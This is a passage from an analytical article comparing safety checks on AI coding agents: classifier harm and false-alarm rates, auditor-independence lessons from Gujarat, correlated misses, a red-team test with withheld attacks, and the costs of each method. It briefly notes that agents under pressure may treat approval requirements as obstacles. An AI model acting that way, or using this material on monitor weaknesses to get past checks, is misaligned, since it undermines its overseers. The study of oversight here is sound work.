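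| Caper | A separate model, shown the effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

An agent sometimes avoids the danger without help, so the harm figures aren't miss rates. The sixth existing system, TS-Guard, shows that a classifier may add little when it lacks the relevant information. It blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 8.8% of the twins, so its verdicts didn't distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones.

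Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, which suit a system that observes effects. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results don't describe the product that Anthropic sells. A further experiment strengthens the case for observing effects. Without the report of effects, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking it to predict the effects from the code reduced the harm but left the false alarms at 61.8%. They fell to 1.0% only when the reviewer had the report of actual effects.

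YoloFS comes closest to a direct test of the actor against a separate judge. After each command, the agent gets a summary of its own file changes and can undo them. It undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper's separate reviewer was used in the same coding software. Separation may not explain the whole difference, because Caper also judges changes before they become permanent, and its reviewer was a different model from the agent. A separate reviewer also helps only if it judges well. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper a weaker reviewer with the same kind of evidence, 33.3% of tasks ended in harm, almost as many as with YoloFS.

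### What independence requires

The environmental auditors in Gujarat were separate from the plants they audited, but they still reported falsely because the plants chose and paid them. In the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, some audit firms worked at the same time for plants that had hired them and at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. These firms reported higher and more truthful pollution readings at the plants the researchers had assigned. The false reports therefore came more from the contract than from any lack of skill.

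Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings. The rules already required qualified staff, limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence, but the reports were still unreliable.

Duflo and colleagues paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. In the second, they paid the most accurate half 52,500 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Reported pollution jumped just as the bonus began, which suggests paying for accuracy helped, though the researchers didn't test the bonus separately.

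A classifier's developer still needs repeat business. Anthropic sells the agent, supplies the classifier, writes its default rules, decides how cautious it should be and publishes much of the evidence about it. It also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans propose about 25% more code changes. A needless block annoys a customer immediately, while a missed action may harm somebody else months later. This gives Anthropic a reason to prefer a lenient classifier, and customers who dislike interruptions won't necessarily object. Anthropic also has a strong reason to avoid disasters, because it would lose customers, but the risk of losing their licences didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from under-reporting pollution.

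The remedies from Gujarat would be fairly easy to apply to AI classifiers. A company could take its classifier from a different developer, as Wu and colleagues did when they combined Claude Code with an OpenAI classifier and a Chinese agent model. It could also have outsiders re-judge a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed, and tie the supplier's payment to the results.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a test for Anthropic. It shared some of the successful attacks and kept others secret for a second test. The classifier's miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The secret attacks made it harder to improve the score without improving the classifier. But Anthropic chose the tester, and the attacks were synthetic, so they can't replace a random check of real decisions.

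A separate classifier can make the same mistakes as the agent even when it has no conflict of interest. Using a second copy of the agent's model in a fresh conversation should remove most of the leniency that models show towards their own work. The second copy can also have a narrower goal. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. But if the model learned something false in training about what a command does, both copies will be wrong about it.

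Using a different model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the tester study, even people and a machine tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their errors had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, but the actual number was 110. Multiplying two miss rates therefore underestimates how much gets past both checks, and the underestimate is likely to be larger for two copies of one model.

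### What each method costs

Fixed lists are the fastest kind of separate check. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses a list of 170 rules and typically returns a verdict within a few milliseconds. On Yang's own set of 300 test cases, it chose the right response, such as allowing or blocking the action, 95.0% of the time. It assigned the correct risk level only 73.7% of the time, so it would be less reliable in a scheme with several control tiers.

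| Method | Delay per checked action | Other costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-label | Almost none | A few more words of model output | Too lenient about the agent's own mistakes |
| Fixed list | Milliseconds (Yang) | Someone must write and update the rules | Misses dangers its authors didn't foresee |
| Separate classifier | About 3 seconds (Wu and colleagues) | About 2 cents per task in model fees | Misreads consent and often can't see a command's effects |
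| Human approval | Until somebody answers | Attention, and a person who is available | Careless approval, especially in long sessions |

Running the command first, as Caper does, adds about half a second to each approved action and a fifth of a cent to each task. That is a small overhead for the reduction in harm, but the method works only for effects that the software can contain and undo. A classifier's delay also matters less than it appears to in the table, because auto mode skips the check for reading files and for most edits within a project.

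Human approval takes by far the most effort if people have to review everything. In OpenAI's illustration, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times in 10,000 actions, compared with three times under automatic review. People might think much harder about each request if they saw three instead of 720, although even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. The form of the request may matter more than the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.
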